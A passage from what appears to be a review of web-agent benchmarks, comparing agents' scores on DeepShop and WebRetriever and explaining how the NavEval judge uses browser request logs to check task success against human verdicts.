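| Gemini Deep Research | 53.3 | 44.0 | 52.9 | 30.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 60.0 | 46.2 | 58.8 | 30.0 |

Unlike the overall rate, the separate scores show where the agents failed. SeeAct got the attributes right in 78 queries but completed only 16 of them, usually because it missed a filter or the sorting order. Browser Use got the attributes right in only 54 queries but completed 48 of them. Some agents had trouble with the websites' controls, and one could not set a price range because it had no action for dragging a slider.

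On DeepShop, searching Google without using the shop worked for 16% of the easy queries, 6% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, so the shortcut that inflated WebVoyager scores mostly fails.

The deep research systems, which write reports from many web pages, are hard to compare with the browser agents. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 queries, and people rather than GPT-4o judged their results. GPT-4o agreed with people on 86% of whole-task verdicts, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because most runs failed. The results aggregator Wizwand lists a later agent, Orchard-GUI-4B, at 64% on DeepShop.

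### WebRetriever and its judge

*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers many more sites, with 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites in several languages. Experts and students wrote the tasks, which include specialist work such as searching academic databases. Agents start from a given site and may not use a search engine.

The benchmark has three tests. In basic navigation, the agent has to reach the right page with the right search and filter settings. In guided navigation, it also receives written instructions for the task. In the full test, it must find the page and extract the correct answer from it. The first two tests have 1,000 tasks each and share 550 of them, and the full test has 100 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that people judged successful.

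| Agent | Basic navigation | Guided navigation | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 9.2 | 17.1 | 6.0 |
| Agent-E | 11.6 | 20.4 | 9.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 16.5 | 24.8 | 8.0 |
| Browser Use | 24.0 | 31.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 28.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 45.2 | 21.0 |
| Average | 21.1 | 29.2 | 11.8 |

The 21.1% average for basic navigation comes from six older agents. Three run on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and none of the 2026 leaders on Online-Mind2Web was tested. Still, WebRetriever seems harder than Online-Mind2Web, where human graders scored Claude 4.5 at 55.0% and Gemini 2.5's computer-use agent at 69.0%.

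Written instructions helped less than one might expect, given that Dong and colleagues produced them from successful runs of the same tasks. With the tasks unchanged, adding or removing the instructions changed the scores of Gemini and Claude by only eight or nine points. Gemini still failed more than half of the tasks with instructions, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

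The models also often reached the right page but failed to give the right answer. In the full test, Gemini scored 43% when it only had to reach the right page and 21% when it also had to give the right answer. Claude scored 34% and 16%.

The judge for this benchmark, NavEval, looks at the requests that the browser sends to the website. When an agent sets a $40 price limit on a shop like Macy's, the browser may send that limit to the server. The request then shows that the filter was applied, even if it isn't visible in the final screenshot. A program removes irrelevant requests and passes the rest to Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the instruction, the agent's actions and the last screenshot.

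NavEval's verdicts matched human judgments on 91.2% of runs, compared with 81.0% for WebJudge using the same model. Most runs were failures, so always answering "failure" would have matched about three quarters of the human judgments, more than the 71.2% that WebJudge matched with GPT-4o. NavEval with GPT-4o matched 86.4% on three of the agents, so the extra information accounts for much of the improvement. NavEval's success rates were one to five points higher than the human ones for every agent.

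NavEval's verdicts on three agents' Online-Mind2Web runs matched human judgments 97.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. The two judges were probably tested on different runs, because the WebJudge figures are identical to those from 2025 and NavEval needs request logs that the earlier evaluation did not use. NavEval also can't be used where these logs are unavailable. Operator, for example, ran only in OpenAI's remote browser, from which Xue and colleagues could collect only the screenshots and descriptions of the actions.
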